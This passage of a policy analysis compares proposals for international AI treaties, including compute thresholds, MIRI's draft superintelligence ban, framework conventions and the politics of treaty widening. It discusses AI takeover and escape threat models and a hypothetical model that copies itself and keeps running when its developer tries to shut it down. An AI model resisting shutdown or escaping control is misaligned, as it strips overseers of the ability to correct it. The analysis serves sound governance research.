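| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could reproduce the ability a year later with half the computation, without having to declare it. The largest training runs have also been growing about fivefold a year, according to the safety report. On that trend, a developer would move from the bottom of the proposed band to the top in about 17 months. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more of the biggest companies' routine work and still miss older dangerous abilities that smaller companies could reproduce.

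These rates may exaggerate what small developers can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If much of the improvement depends on scale, a developer well below the threshold gains less from it than the averages suggest. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained with similar amounts of computation and found that capability still rose over time, so scale doesn't explain all of the improvement.

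Developers can also start from an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting a model to a new task typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. A rule that counted each training run separately would miss most of these adaptations.

The computation a model uses to answer questions also weakens the threshold. A model can produce better answers by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best, but the European and former American thresholds that Ansari surveys count only training. In Ansari's example, an ability needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it does much more work for each answer. A developer taking the second approach would be at 1% of a 10²⁶ threshold.

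*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of the computation used for training and for inference (running the finished model), with a weight on each. With equal weights, a hundredfold cut in training and a hundredfold increase in inference would cancel out, as in Ansari's example. The paper acknowledges that the method is imperfect. It would also be awkward to use in a treaty, because training happens once, before release, whereas customers may later run the model in ways its developer never planned.

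Barnett adds that running a model at a dangerous scale may also require large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That would help as long as causing harm took more than a few chips. The problem is harder once someone has trained a model that is dangerous at ordinary levels of use, because a developer can easily copy the model and can't prove it has deleted every copy.

Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring more sites under inspection and expose more secrets. If they leave it unchanged, though, it may end up covering very little. In 1987 a group of governments agreed to control exports of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and by 2012, according to Vaynman and Volpe, those controls covered only 7% of drone systems.

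### Could monitors built for warning later enforce limits?

Barnett argues that governments need largely the same equipment to steer or slow AI development as to halt it, because in each case they must know where the chips are and what the largest clusters are doing. On this view, Daley's agreement would be a useful first step even for people who want much stricter rules. Once monitors could confirm the size of every declared run, governments could limit that size without building a new monitoring system.

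That would deepen the agreement rather than widen it, since it would still cover only large training runs. The same system could help widen the agreement if governments later wanted rules on running advanced models in large data centres. It would help much less with biological design tools or drones that need only a few chips, because the monitors would not be watching the computers that ran them.

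Limits would also require more reliable monitoring than warnings do. Hiding a run under Daley's agreement gains a state some surprise, but under a cap it gains the state something its rival has given up. In the earlier example, suppose a cap raised the gain from undetected cheating from 20 units to 45. Detection would then have to be 60% likely instead of 40%, and the necessary inspections would expose secrets worth 10 units instead of 6. To justify the inspections, the agreement would have to be worth more than before, which it might be if both governments had become more afraid of an unrestrained race.

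Monitoring inference would be harder still. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people use AI models, and found that 15 already had some basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. Tools that work on a company's customers may therefore be of little use in a treaty between two great powers.

Governments might also refuse to build the monitoring system because they know it could later be used to enforce a cap. A leader who would accept warnings but never a cap has a reason to keep the monitors weak, or to keep the right to shut them out. Governments may also not use the inspection powers they have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none had done so as of 2021.

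Monitoring designed to give warning would probably make later limits cheaper and quicker to introduce, because engineers would have tested the equipment and both governments would know what it revealed. That could matter a great deal if an accident suddenly made leaders want a cap. Before then, monitoring would give them little direct reason to want one. Each government might learn that the other's largest training runs were growing faster than it had thought, but this could just as easily lead it to race harder as to seek a cap.

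## The case for starting with superintelligence itself

A treaty that only gives warning of large training runs leaves every government free to carry them out. Supporters of starting with superintelligence want the first treaty to stop anyone from building it until people know how to control it, and they accept that this treaty would be much harder to negotiate.

### The argument in three steps

Advocates of starting with superintelligence argue that the worst danger comes from building it at all. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who heads the pro-ban campaign group ControlAI, argues that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue objectives of their own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,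 think humanity could probably survive the harm people do with AI, including wars and engineered pandemics. They don't think it would survive AI that permanently took power from humans. They cite experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and argue that governments don't accept anything close to that risk from nuclear plants.

If that is right, rules on particular uses don't address the main danger, because they assume that an AI system does what people tell it. Miotti thinks American safety tests and export controls also fall short because they treat AI as a weapon that someone controls.

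Nobody can reliably predict how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model, so Scher and colleagues want governments to halt the growth of training runs well before that point. Once such a model exists, inspectors have to control the computers that can run it as well as those that can train another. If the model can also do AI research, that research may make it possible to train successors on too few chips for inspectors to track.

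A late treaty could still help if the dangerous model remained under human control, though it would be useless once a system had escaped. Scher and colleagues say only that a late treaty would need more invasive measures. How much is lost by waiting therefore depends on how suddenly AI becomes uncontrollable.

### The agreement MIRI drafted

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group where Scher and colleagues work, published their draft in November 2025. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the limits apply well before AI reaches that point, and the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

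| Training run, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Prohibited above 10²³ |

The upper limit is one hundredth of the level where the Strategic Foresight Group's proposed band begins. It is also below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the treaty would forbid new training runs of a size that companies have already completed. People could keep using existing models.

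The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a cap on computation would fail without it. They assume that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years, an ability that took 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single Nvidia H100 chip could perform in about five hours. The trend may not hold for such small runs, but even half of it would put the work beyond the reach of inspectors who watch data centres.

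Governments would enforce the research ban through intelligence work, interviews with scientists, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research.

Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations.

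The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. The council could amend the agreement by consensus, and its changes would bind all parties without their ratification. While the council had only two members, they could widen the agreement in a week, for instance to cover a new method of building AI. Under the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, any party can block an amendment. The faster process would be useful, but countries without a seat on the council would be agreeing in advance to rules they hadn't seen.

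Requiring consensus also weakens inspections. A state must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council orders it to, but the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a council of 15 states that can order inspections by majority vote. The later design is probably easier for the two powers to accept, though each would have to rely more on its own spies.

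Enforcement extends to countries outside the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that parties need not act against outsiders themselves, but must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by others. These measures start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party could sabotage a facility through a cyberattack or bomb it. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but a country that never joined has made no such promise. The draft cites attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents for using force, but both countries were much weaker than their attackers, so these cases are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in the United States or China.

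### Smaller first steps

In a footnote to the earlier draft, MIRI advises governments against starting with measures that let AI development continue but keep open the option of stopping it. It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. MIRI says its staff are still working on proposals for governments that prefer this approach.

Scher and colleagues concede more. They accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and they set out a path by which it might develop:

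1. The American and Chinese leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. The two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits on training and research, and test ways to verify them.
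4. The full agreement takes effect.

Scher and colleagues present this as a proposal in one part of the paper and as a hypothetical scenario, rather than a recommendation, in another. They note that it resembles how past arms control developed and lets governments act now. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September 2026 would belong to the second step.

The hardest part is getting from the second step to the third, when governments go from telling each other about training runs to giving them up. The earlier steps would provide equipment and working contacts but wouldn't by themselves make a government want a ban, so reaching one seems to depend on leaders becoming more afraid along the way.

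### Three other designs

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed to prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and to regulate developers from 10²¹ upwards. Parties would review the limits every year and negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency. The cap could end once that agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. MIRI chose the same 10²⁴ limit two years later. If training efficiency tripled each year, this limit was looser in practice, since 10²⁴ operations in 2025 could achieve what had taken about 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023.

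*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals made since 2023. Most used computation to decide which models to regulate, but their thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory work above a second, higher threshold.

Scholefield and colleagues instead recommend a conditional treaty. Developers above a threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would test each model periodically during development, and states would have to pause the work if an institute found the risk unacceptable. Companies could otherwise continue, so a government that doubts the danger would give up little by signing.

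The weakness of this approach is that it depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to make valid, reliable and comprehensive, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that answers hard questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. They are also unclear about what happens when the results are inconclusive. They say that developers must convince the institutes that the risk is acceptable, in which case inconclusive results would stop the work. But they also say that a pause follows when an institute finds the risk unacceptable, in which case the work would continue. Since many results would probably be inconclusive, negotiators would have to settle this first.

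*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, is a plan in three phases. The first is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second builds international institutions that can survive rivalry between states, and the third develops the science needed to keep very powerful AI under human control. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan, the first phase would ban both AI that improves other AI and systems that can escape their environments. It would also require developers to keep their models predictable and to get a licence for models above a certain size.

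All four designs are meant to prevent the same disaster, but they differ in how much they cover and how much they would change:

| Design | Scope | Depth at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti's cap | Narrow: mainly large training runs | Deep: bans the largest |
| Conditional treaty | Narrow: models above a threshold and their developers | Fairly shallow until an institute orders a pause |
| *A Narrow Path* | Broad: several kinds of AI, licences and new institutions | Deep: 20 years without superintelligence |
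| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Broad: training, research, chips and chip factories | Deep: bans training and research that companies already do |

An agreement that starts with the gravest danger can still be broad. The one Scher and colleagues propose has a single aim, but to achieve it, the agreement covers most of the activities that a later treaty might have added. It still leaves out many other problems, such as terrorists misusing existing models and armies using them to choose targets.

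### Do Washington and Beijing want a ban?

Miotti says that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true of a country that knows what it is building. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests that two governments sure enough of the danger would each stop without a treaty, though they might still want one to restrain other countries. A treaty would matter most to governments that were worried but unsure, and afraid of being the only one to stop.

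Public statements in the autumn of 2026, however, mostly opposed limits on AI. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing into regulation would lose the race to China. According to Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, China's government also rejected calls to slow down, which it saw as an American attempt to stay dominant. VOA reports that in November Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, using the word to mean AI in general.

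The American statements are consistent with a deadlock, but the Chinese ones are harder to interpret. In June, President Xi warned of a loss of control over AI, and a month later he called on countries to work together to prevent it. A government that fears the technology but suspects its rival's motives might accept a ban it could verify. China had some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for slowing down while keeping democracies' lead "as large as possible". Under those terms, China would give up its chance to catch up.

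Some American politicians want to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called in September for a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and prohibit superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, also called for a prohibition in November. Neither decides American foreign policy, and Chang Jun Yan, a security scholar in Singapore, told the BBC that a deal between the United States and China would be "next to impossible".

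Supporters reply that leaders could change their minds quickly after a frightening accident, and diplomats would then need a text ready. This is a good reason to draft the agreement now, but a weaker reason to refuse smaller agreements in the meantime, unless those would make a ban harder to get.

Scher and colleagues also explain why they think an agreement among fewer countries would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, while a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher objected to racing ahead of China because the American lead would leave only a couple of months to solve the safety problems.

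### What inspectors would have to find and see

A low limit on training is harder to verify than a high one because smaller clusters can break it. A thousand H100s running at full speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million of these chips into China. If a government hid 1% of the lower figure in one building, it could carry out a banned run of this size.

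Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. They hope that some of the people involved would be worried enough to report it.

The agreement would also require developers to show inspectors all the code and data for a medium-sized run, and its technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. Daley, by contrast, proposed filtering to reduce the fear of spying. A halt might make some of this information less valuable, since nobody could legally use a rival's training methods in a larger run. But information about the location of chips or the security of a data centre would be as useful to an attacker as before.

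### How such a treaty might fail in China

In June 2025, the research organisation Apart Research ran an exercise in which participants looked for flaws in *A Narrow Path*. One entry, *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, considered how its treaty might fail in China and found four weak points:

- **Regulators.** The plan relies on national agencies that are independent of politics, which is unrealistic in a one-party state. Officials or favoured companies could press an agency to overlook a training run.
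- **Local governments.** They profit from AI companies and might shield them. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors, until the central government sent its own inspectors.
- **Companies.** A laboratory could train several models below the licensing threshold, then merge them into a more capable one.
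- **The national government.** China has reason to comply while it needs foreign chips, but less once it can make enough of its own.

One author wrote these scenarios, and most of the evidence comes from other industries. The pollution case is the most useful because it also shows a remedy. The critique suggests using China's civil nuclear industry as a model, where the International Atomic Energy Agency works with competent national bodies that are not independent of the Communist Party. It also recommends rewards for joining, such as access to advanced chips. A reviewer of another entry, Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), also noted that its first phase gives states little incentive to join.

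MIRI's agreement depends less on independent regulators because American inspectors would be at the sites. Its success could still depend on local officials, since someone would have to find every cluster of more than 16 chips within 120 days.

The critique adds that the United States and its leading AI companies may be a bigger obstacle than China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies the turnover of senior officials every four years as one American weakness. Even if two presidents agreed, their governments would need agencies able to test models, set thresholds and carry out decisions.

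### Ending the limits

A government that accepts a cap will want to know when it can end. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including years of success in research on controlling AI, agreement among experts that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They leave the details open. In *New report*, an online discussion of their agreement, one commenter objected that it has no exit plan. Another replied that its governing body could decide once developers had produced credible evidence of safety, and that anything more specific would be guesswork.

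In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how parties might raise a cap in steps. None of the eight arms and environmental treaty regimes he reviewed defined conditions for ending because it had succeeded. The regimes mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

Finke compares possible conditions for ending the cap by how accurately they track the danger, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have a precedent. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness for AI would track the danger more accurately but be harder to measure. Parties could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, though someone who wanted to keep the cap might cause an incident on purpose.

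He recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties can't agree on them in time, they may extend the cap for two years or end it.

A state could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based that period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre, which has taken as little as four months. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, and the departing state must first give up or disable its large clusters. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence.

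The two plans also favour different sides in a stalemate. Suppose that after five years one great power still thinks AI is too dangerous and the other wants to resume developing it. Under Finke's plan, the power that wants to resume could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, and the cap would apparently lapse. Under MIRI's, the cautious power could veto any relaxation indefinitely, and the other could leave only by surrendering its chips. A time limit would probably persuade more hesitant governments to join, but, as Finke acknowledges, companies could use the years before it expired to prepare for a faster race.

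## The case for a broad framework with protocols added later

Governments that start with terrorism, military decisions, computing power or superintelligence have to choose now which danger a treaty should address. Supporters of a framework convention would put off most of that choice. Governments would first agree on aims, general duties and a permanent forum, then add specific rules in protocols as they learned more about AI or became more willing to accept limits.

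### What separate treaties leave out

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas call the usual method piecemeal because states regulate one part of a problem as they understand it at the time, and set up no procedure for the rest. A treaty on autonomous weapons, for instance, would leave nobody responsible for noticing that AI could also help design pathogens. Diplomats who wanted rules on that would have to organise a new conference and decide again whom to invite.

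Villalobos and Maas also fear that separate treaties would divide the world into blocs. They imagine one treaty among the United States and its allies on the safety of AI models, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might sponsor another among countries that felt excluded, with firm duties to share AI's benefits. A single convention could include general promises on both safety and sharing benefits. Powerful states would also find it harder to pick new partners for each topic, and smaller states would be assured of a place in later talks.

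The other main argument for a broad framework is that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years or which rules will work. Multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so mistakes in a detailed text written in a hurry could last for decades. Adding protocols later lets governments wait until they know more before they agree on detailed rules. The risk of waiting is that companies and armies may come to depend on a technology before anyone has agreed how to restrict it.

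A framework convention's general duties are binding even when they are as vague as a promise to take "measures". Usually, only states that have joined the convention may join its protocols.

Villalobos and Maas recommend combining a broad framework with some detailed rules, as the Basel Convention on hazardous waste did. It had detailed rules on transporting waste from the start and left liability to a later protocol. Their AI convention would immediately ban a few kinds of system and set up basic verification that the conference of the parties could improve without a new protocol. It would also list protocols that the parties had to negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, and reward compliance with access to markets or to AI's benefits. The list might speed up negotiations, but a duty to negotiate doesn't guarantee a result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has required its nuclear powers to negotiate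 on disarmament since 1970, and they still have nuclear weapons.

### Nine possible protocols

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, worked out a design of this kind for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They suggest nine protocols as illustrations:

| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Share AI's benefits | Access to safe AI tools and skills; AI for global public goods, such as vaccines; distribution of the income from AI |
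| Reduce global risks | Public safety; concentration of power; mass persuasion; military use |
| Decide together | Decisions on AI that affect all of humanity; a global discussion of human-level and sentient AI |

Military AI, the subject of the American and Chinese presidents' understandings, is only one of the nine. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would start with public safety, by which they mean the loss of human control over AI and its use to cause mass harm. Their reasons are that the harm could be enormous, it could come within a few years, and every society wants to avoid it. Under a broad framework, then, governments would still have to choose what to cover first when they picked the first protocol, and they would use the same criteria of severity and shared interest.

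The protocol would oblige each state to keep unacceptably dangerous systems off its territory and to cooperate with inspectors. Other systems would face rules in proportion to their risk:

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No international restriction |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
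| Unacceptable | Nobody may build the system until adequate safeguards exist |

A council would make the political decisions, with advice from a scientific commission, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, though it should eventually apply everywhere.

Because the tiers depend on risk rather than a list of technologies, officials could respond to a new danger by moving a system to a higher tier. But the risk is hard to measure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear plants, which typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from long experience with reactors and their parts. If experts put the yearly chance of an AI system causing a catastrophe anywhere between one in 100 and one in a million, governments could argue for almost any tier.

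### Tracing a new capability through five clauses

Suppose 60 states have joined a framework convention and a protocol on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Testers then discover that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations can copy itself onto other computers and keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. Forty-four parties want rules on such models, but sixteen object, including the developer's home country. The outcome depends on how the drafters allowed the scope to grow.

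The parties could negotiate another protocol. If they decide by consensus, as in the talks on conventional weapons, any one of the 60 can block it. If they need only a two-thirds vote, which is 40 votes, the 44 can adopt it. But the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and the developer's country would stay out.

Drafters can instead list what a treaty covers in an annex that the parties change by vote. The convention on trade in endangered species works this way. A two-thirds majority adds a species, the change takes effect 90 days after the meeting, and a party that enters a reservation in time doesn't have to apply it. With a similar annex of dangerous AI capabilities, the 44 could add self-copying within months, without a vote in any parliament. If every party voted, it would take 21 to block the change, though the developer's country could opt out by entering a reservation.

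An **adjustment** changes a number for something the treaty already covers. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer allows this for chemicals it controls. The 44 couldn't use an adjustment to add self-copying as a new subject, but they could lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Again, 21 votes could block them. If they succeeded, the developer's country would have to comply or leave the treaty. The lower threshold would also cover every harmless model of the same size.

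Under **tacit acceptance**, parties that don't object to a treaty change are treated as having accepted it. Most technical changes to the main treaty on safety at sea take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half the world's merchant tonnage do. A change doesn't bind a state that objects to it. In a treaty with 60 parties, 16 objections would fall short of the one-third threshold. But if an AI treaty also counted each party's share of AI chips, as the sea treaty counts tonnage, the United States and China together could probably block any change.

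Many treaties also have a **review conference**, often every five years, where the parties examine whether the treaty still works. It normally decides by consensus, so any party can block its conclusions. Those conclusions don't change the treaty's text, but the parties can agree that the existing wording applies to something new, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention have done for advances in biology. If testers found the self-copying model a year after the last conference, the next one might be four years away.

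Only the adjustment would bind the developer's country against its will. A government that expected to lose such votes would probably demand a veto before joining. The annex and tacit acceptance mainly help when governments don't mind a new rule but would take years to ratify it.

A willing majority may also extend a treaty to cover something other than the gravest danger. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes Chinese and Russian proposals for a protocol to the convention, which states signed in Hanoi in 2025. China would make it a crime to deliberately spread false information with AI. Russia would add criminal uses of AI, along with extremism and offences involving historical content. Both countries made their proposals before anyone had seen how the convention works in practice. A ban on AI-generated falsehoods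 could help a government prosecute its critics, and it would do nothing about a model that copies itself.

### Many institutions instead of one

The Carnegie Endowment, which predicted overlapping arrangements for AI, thinks new conventions will be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term. It sees advantages in having many bodies, because separate groups can work at the same time on scientific understanding, standards, security and the sharing of benefits, and can start with non-binding promises. On this view, the United States and China shouldn't have to wait for 190 other governments before discussing military AI.

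Carnegie's own examples suggest that the two approaches are compatible. It describes climate governance as a collection of overlapping bodies that includes the UN's framework convention on climate change, development banks, city networks and the G20. It also wants countries to negotiate shared principles from the outset to avoid gaps and duplication, which is much of what a framework convention would do.

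The remaining disagreement is whether a framework is worth the diplomatic effort now. Carnegie treats cyberspace as a warning because discord among the major powers left the governance of cyberspace extremely fragmented. This fragmentation is a reason to try for a common framework on AI, but similar discord could prevent one, as President Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" in November 2026 suggests.

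### Vague duties and slow protocols

A text that needs everyone's consent can be only as strong as the most reluctant government allows. Villalobos and Maas accept much of this objection. Some states would treat the general duties as all they had to do, and others would join the convention but refuse the protocols. People might also believe that governments had dealt with AI when they hadn't. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states turn to a framework when they are already deadlocked, so they will probably find the protocols hard to negotiate too.

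The record on timing mostly supports her. The Kyoto Protocol came into force 11 years after the UN's climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The Cartagena and Nagoya Protocols followed the biodiversity convention by 10 and 21 years, but the ozone protocol followed its convention by only four months. The longest gaps exaggerate the delay somewhat, because negotiators didn't start work on every later agreement right away.

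The hybrid design is meant to put some firm rules in the first text, but this works only where states already agree on something demanding. Villalobos and Maas cite as evidence of agreement UN General Assembly resolutions that call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some AI should be illegal. Governments gave up nothing by supporting those resolutions. One suggested ban would cover highly advanced systems capable of long-range planning, which AI companies are working hard to build. Governments ready to accept that ban would have little need for a framework to prepare them for it.

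### The Council of Europe's convention as a test

Governments have already adopted one framework convention on AI. The Council of Europe began studying the idea in 2019, and its 46 members drafted the text with the EU and several outside states, including the United States and Japan. Villalobos and Maas want something different because they think that most of the convention's duties repeat existing international law and that it does too little about the risks of advanced models.

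Some of the wording is very weak. Each party must "assess the need" for a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, so a government could comply by deciding that no ban is needed. Parties may also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies directly, as Norway has said it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* presents this choice as one feature that combines European and American priorities. The compromise may have helped to win an American signature, but the United States hasn't ratified the convention. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) counts most private-sector activity among the convention's exemptions and expects these exemptions to limit its effectiveness.

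The EU, the only party to the convention so far, will apply it to companies through its existing AI Act. Portfolio explains that the EU could ratify first because it already had that law. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the convention has therefore been shallow even for the EU.

Vague duties haven't made ratification quick either. The Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force after 27 months. The UN's climate convention took 22 months to come into force and the biodiversity convention 19, though a European convention on air pollution took 40. Ten of the AI convention's 21 signatories signed on the first day, and only Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed in 2026. The convention needs three ratifications from Council of Europe members. These will probably have to come from the 15 members that have signed, which include Britain, Norway and Ukraine but no EU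 country.

The treaty would largely not cover the self-copying model. While the model was in a laboratory, the research exemption would probably apply. Once it was on sale, governments would have a general duty to manage its risks, but a specific rule on self-copying would probably need an amendment or a further instrument. Under the text published by the Council of Europe, its Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment before it goes to the parties. Every member government sits on that committee, so some that never ratified the treaty could help block the change.

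A further instrument could take effect without every party's acceptance, and the convention's preamble allows for one. But the conference meant to consider such additions can't meet until the convention is in force, and no protocol appears to exist yet. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page instead lists a September 2026 recommendation on education and an October parliamentary resolution on protecting workers, neither of which binds governments.

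## Why a narrow agreement might widen, and why it might not

Supporters of a framework convention are relying on governments to add protocols later, and most people who favour a narrow first treaty also expect governments to expand it. Political scientists have described several ways a first agreement can lead to a wider one, and several ways it can hinder one. They worked these out mainly from European integration, trade and environmental treaties, where the parties were seldom military rivals.

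### Trust from kept promises

If two governments sign a limited agreement and each sees the other keep it, each can become more confident that the other would keep a more demanding one. This should help most in an assurance game, where the main obstacle to cooperation is the fear of being the only one to hold back.

The more tempting an agreement is to break, the more reason a government has to trust a rival that keeps it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is reliable, and that a reliable rival would keep any agreement 99% of the time. If the first agreement requires so little that an unreliable rival would keep it 95% of the time, seeing the rival comply should raise that estimate to only 51%. If the agreement is demanding enough that an unreliable rival would keep it only 30% of the time, the estimate should rise to 77%.

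Negotiators usually take the easy subjects first, so their early record tends to be a poor guide to whether they can settle the harder subjects that remain. Trade shows this pattern. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) studies the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Tariffs were very high after the Second World War, and governments had good reason to make easy cuts in 1947 to establish a track record. Their cuts in the next four rounds were far more modest.

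A first agreement therefore builds more trust if it requires the parties to give something up, but that also makes it harder to sign. And trust may not carry over from one subject to another. A government that reports cyber incidents honestly could still hide a data centre, because it would gain much more from hiding a data centre than from hiding an incident.

### Inspectors and offices that already exist

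A treaty can make later rules cheaper even if it doesn't increase trust between the parties. Suppose an inspection agency costs 100 units to set up, plus 20 for each subject it monitors, and rules on a second subject would be worth 60 units to the parties. They wouldn't create an agency for that subject alone, which would cost 120 units, but they would add the subject to an existing agency's work for 20.

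A narrow agreement can widen in this way only if the new task resembles the old one. For example, monitoring how companies run large models would resemble monitoring how they train them. The parties must also want the new rules.

Governments may also fear that a first agreement will weaken their position in the next negotiation. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, used game theory to show how this could happen. A state that invests heavily in complying with an agreement may end up with worse alternatives to cooperation, and so less bargaining power. He found that uncertainty about this effect is an obstacle to deep cooperation. For example, a country that had moved all its large clusters into declared facilities might have few alternatives if the next round of talks went badly. The same investment that makes widening easier could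 therefore make governments more hesitant to sign the first agreement.

### Spillover between linked problems

The best-known theory of widening comes from the political scientist Ernst Haas, who studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. He called the process spillover. Governments agree on joint rules for one sector, find that the rules can't achieve their purpose because a neighbouring sector lies outside them, and extend the rules to that sector, where the same thing may happen again. A common market in coal and steel, for instance, would not work well if national transport policies kept the materials from moving freely. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) traces how Haas and others developed the theory.

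A later European example shows a stronger link. Once governments decided to let people move freely within the single market, they could no longer rely on checks at their internal borders. Each government then cared whom the others admitted from outside, which led them towards common visa and asylum policies.

The equivalent for AI might be a cap on training that developers got around by using more computation to run their models. Governments that cared about the cap's purpose would then have a reason to extend their rules to running models.

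Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. In 1958 he expected a European political community to emerge before the end of the 12-year transition set by the Treaty of Rome. But the French president Charles de Gaulle paralysed the Community's work in 1965 and 1966, and in the mid-1970s Haas declared his theory obsolete. The theory regained support after European integration picked up in the 1980s, but by then its supporters had added conditions. Niemann and Schmitter think spillover happens only if officials find the pressure to extend the rules compelling. Officials are more likely to find it compelling when the original aim matters a great deal to them and depends heavily on the neighbouring subject.

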